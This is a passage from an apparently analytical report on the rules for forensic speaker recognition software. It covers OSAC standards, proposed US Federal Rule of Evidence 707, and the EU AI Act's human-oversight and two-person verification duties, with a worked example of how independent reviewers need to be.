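OSAC's guide to forensic speaker recognition, last revised in December 2024, describes seven approaches and recommends none over the others. One combines software with phonetic analysis.

The guide permits a phonetician to contribute but does not set a minimum. It notes that the phonetic part may include every feature experts normally examine or only a few. Two laboratories could therefore both say they combined software with human analysis, even if one phonetician spent ten hours on the voices and the other only checked their pitch.

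OSAC lists the guide as a proposed standard on its Registry, a catalogue of standards it recommends. OSAC explicitly limits its more detailed guidance on data and populations to software under human supervision.

On 1 October 2025, OSAC closed the speaker recognition subcommittee that wrote these documents, along with those for fire investigation and forensic dentistry. Standards already on the Registry remain valid for now, and OSAC can still add speaker recognition standards published by other organisations, such as the Audio Engineering Society (AES). The society's standard AES76 (AES, 2022) began in the OSAC group, but it covers collecting speech samples at temporary locations, not reviewing results.

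A successor to the subcommittee may be forming. The IAFPA conference programme listed two meetings of a "Scientific Working Group on Forensic Speaker Recognition (OSAC)" in July 2026. Their listed leader appears to be Larry Kinkaid, the subcommittee's last chair according to OSAC's *Members and Affiliates* (2025). The working group's official status is unclear. At the same conference, Kelly and Alexander said the subcommittee's dissolution had hindered American work on standards, and they did not mention a replacement.

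### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts may also get a rule on machine-generated evidence. Rule 702 already requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a witness would fall under Rule 702. The proposed rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

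The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It was not in force in December 2026 and could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, because the Supreme Court and Congress also have a role in the process.

Rule 707 would stop a party from avoiding Rule 702 by submitting a likelihood ratio without calling an expert, but it would not require a phonetician to review the software's result. If an expert testifies, Rule 702 applies directly, and the court can examine both the software and any changes the expert made to its result. An expert who had raised a ratio of 158 to "extremely strong support", as in *Ahmed*, would have to show that this was a reliable application of a reliable method. But neither rule specifies a test or an acceptable error rate, so much would still depend on what the opposing lawyer asked.

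### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists these systems by use and does not name forensic speaker comparison. Several entries could still apply, depending on who uses the software and for what purpose.

| Use of the software | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Police search a database of known voices for the caller | High-risk, as remote biometric identification |
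| A police laboratory compares the call with one suspect's interview | Arguable, under an entry on evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| A court-appointed expert makes the same comparison for a judge | Arguable, under an entry on helping judges to research and interpret facts |
| A private expert makes it for the defence | Probably outside the law enforcement entries |

The second row is the usual forensic case. A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of evidence, which is not quite the same as its reliability, so the comparison falls outside the entry if the entry is read narrowly. A broad reading would cover any software that helps the police weigh evidence. The Act also excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, but this exclusion hardly fits a case in which the suspect denies being the caller. A cautious police laboratory would plan to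 meet the high-risk duties.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those meant only to improve the result of a completed human activity. Whether the exemption applies may therefore depend on whether the software is used before or after the phonetician reaches a conclusion. A supplier might argue that software used to check a finished conclusion is exempt, but the argument is weaker if the software's score can then change what the laboratory reports.

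For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires suppliers to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
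- intervene or stop the system

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override or reverse a result, but does not recommend doing so. A laboratory can probably comply with it and still follow the 2021 consensus, which treats the calculated likelihood ratio as the expert's conclusion. The practitioner can refuse to use the software on a whispered call, or withhold a ratio that the validation does not support, without giving a personal estimate instead.

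An extra rule for remote biometric identification requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate. The police also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on such a match alone.

The Act originally applied the duties for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A laboratory can rely on the later date only if the amendment is in force. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply, so older software could remain in use for years without meeting Article 14.

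### Requiring a reviewer without testing the review

A laboratory could satisfy Article 14 even if its reviewer makes the results worse. The reviewer in the earlier example added more errors than they removed, but might still be well trained, alert to automation bias and free to overrule the machine. The Act requires suppliers to state the accuracy of a high-risk system, but that figure measures the software's output before a reviewer changes it.

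Knowing a system's limits is not enough either. Carragher and Hancock told participants how accurate a face-matching system was, but the participants still did worse than the system alone.

The two-person check comes closer to a measurable safeguard, because its value depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose a voice search returns 1,000 matches, 44 of them wrong, and each reviewer would confirm 98% of the correct matches and 70% of the wrong ones. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, both confirm about 918 correct matches and 22 wrong ones, so 2.3% of the confirmed matches are wrong. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, they confirm about 937 correct matches and 31 wrong ones, and the share that is wrong rises to 3.2%.

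The Act requires the two reviewers to verify the match separately, so one cannot simply copy the other. But two phoneticians with the same training may miss the same errors even when working separately, and the true figure would then lie somewhere between the two rates. The independent check also rejects 38 correct matches instead of 19. The Act does not require anyone to collect the figures needed to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

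A standard could require laboratories to produce those figures by testing their whole procedure with and without the review and reporting both sets of results. Laboratories that report the software's ratio unadjusted would need only the test without the review.

European data protection law makes such tests harder to arrange. Tina Cambier-Langeveld, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the Dutch immigration service, told the IAFPA conference that real case recordings are the ideal material for validation, but speech usually counts as personal data. Removing names and other identifying content may not be enough if someone could still recognise the voice. It is also unsettled whether the law should always treat speaker embeddings as biometric data, which can bring stricter rules. A laboratory that wants to test its reviewers on old cases therefore needs a legal basis for reusing the recordings,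 and it must also know reliably who was speaking.
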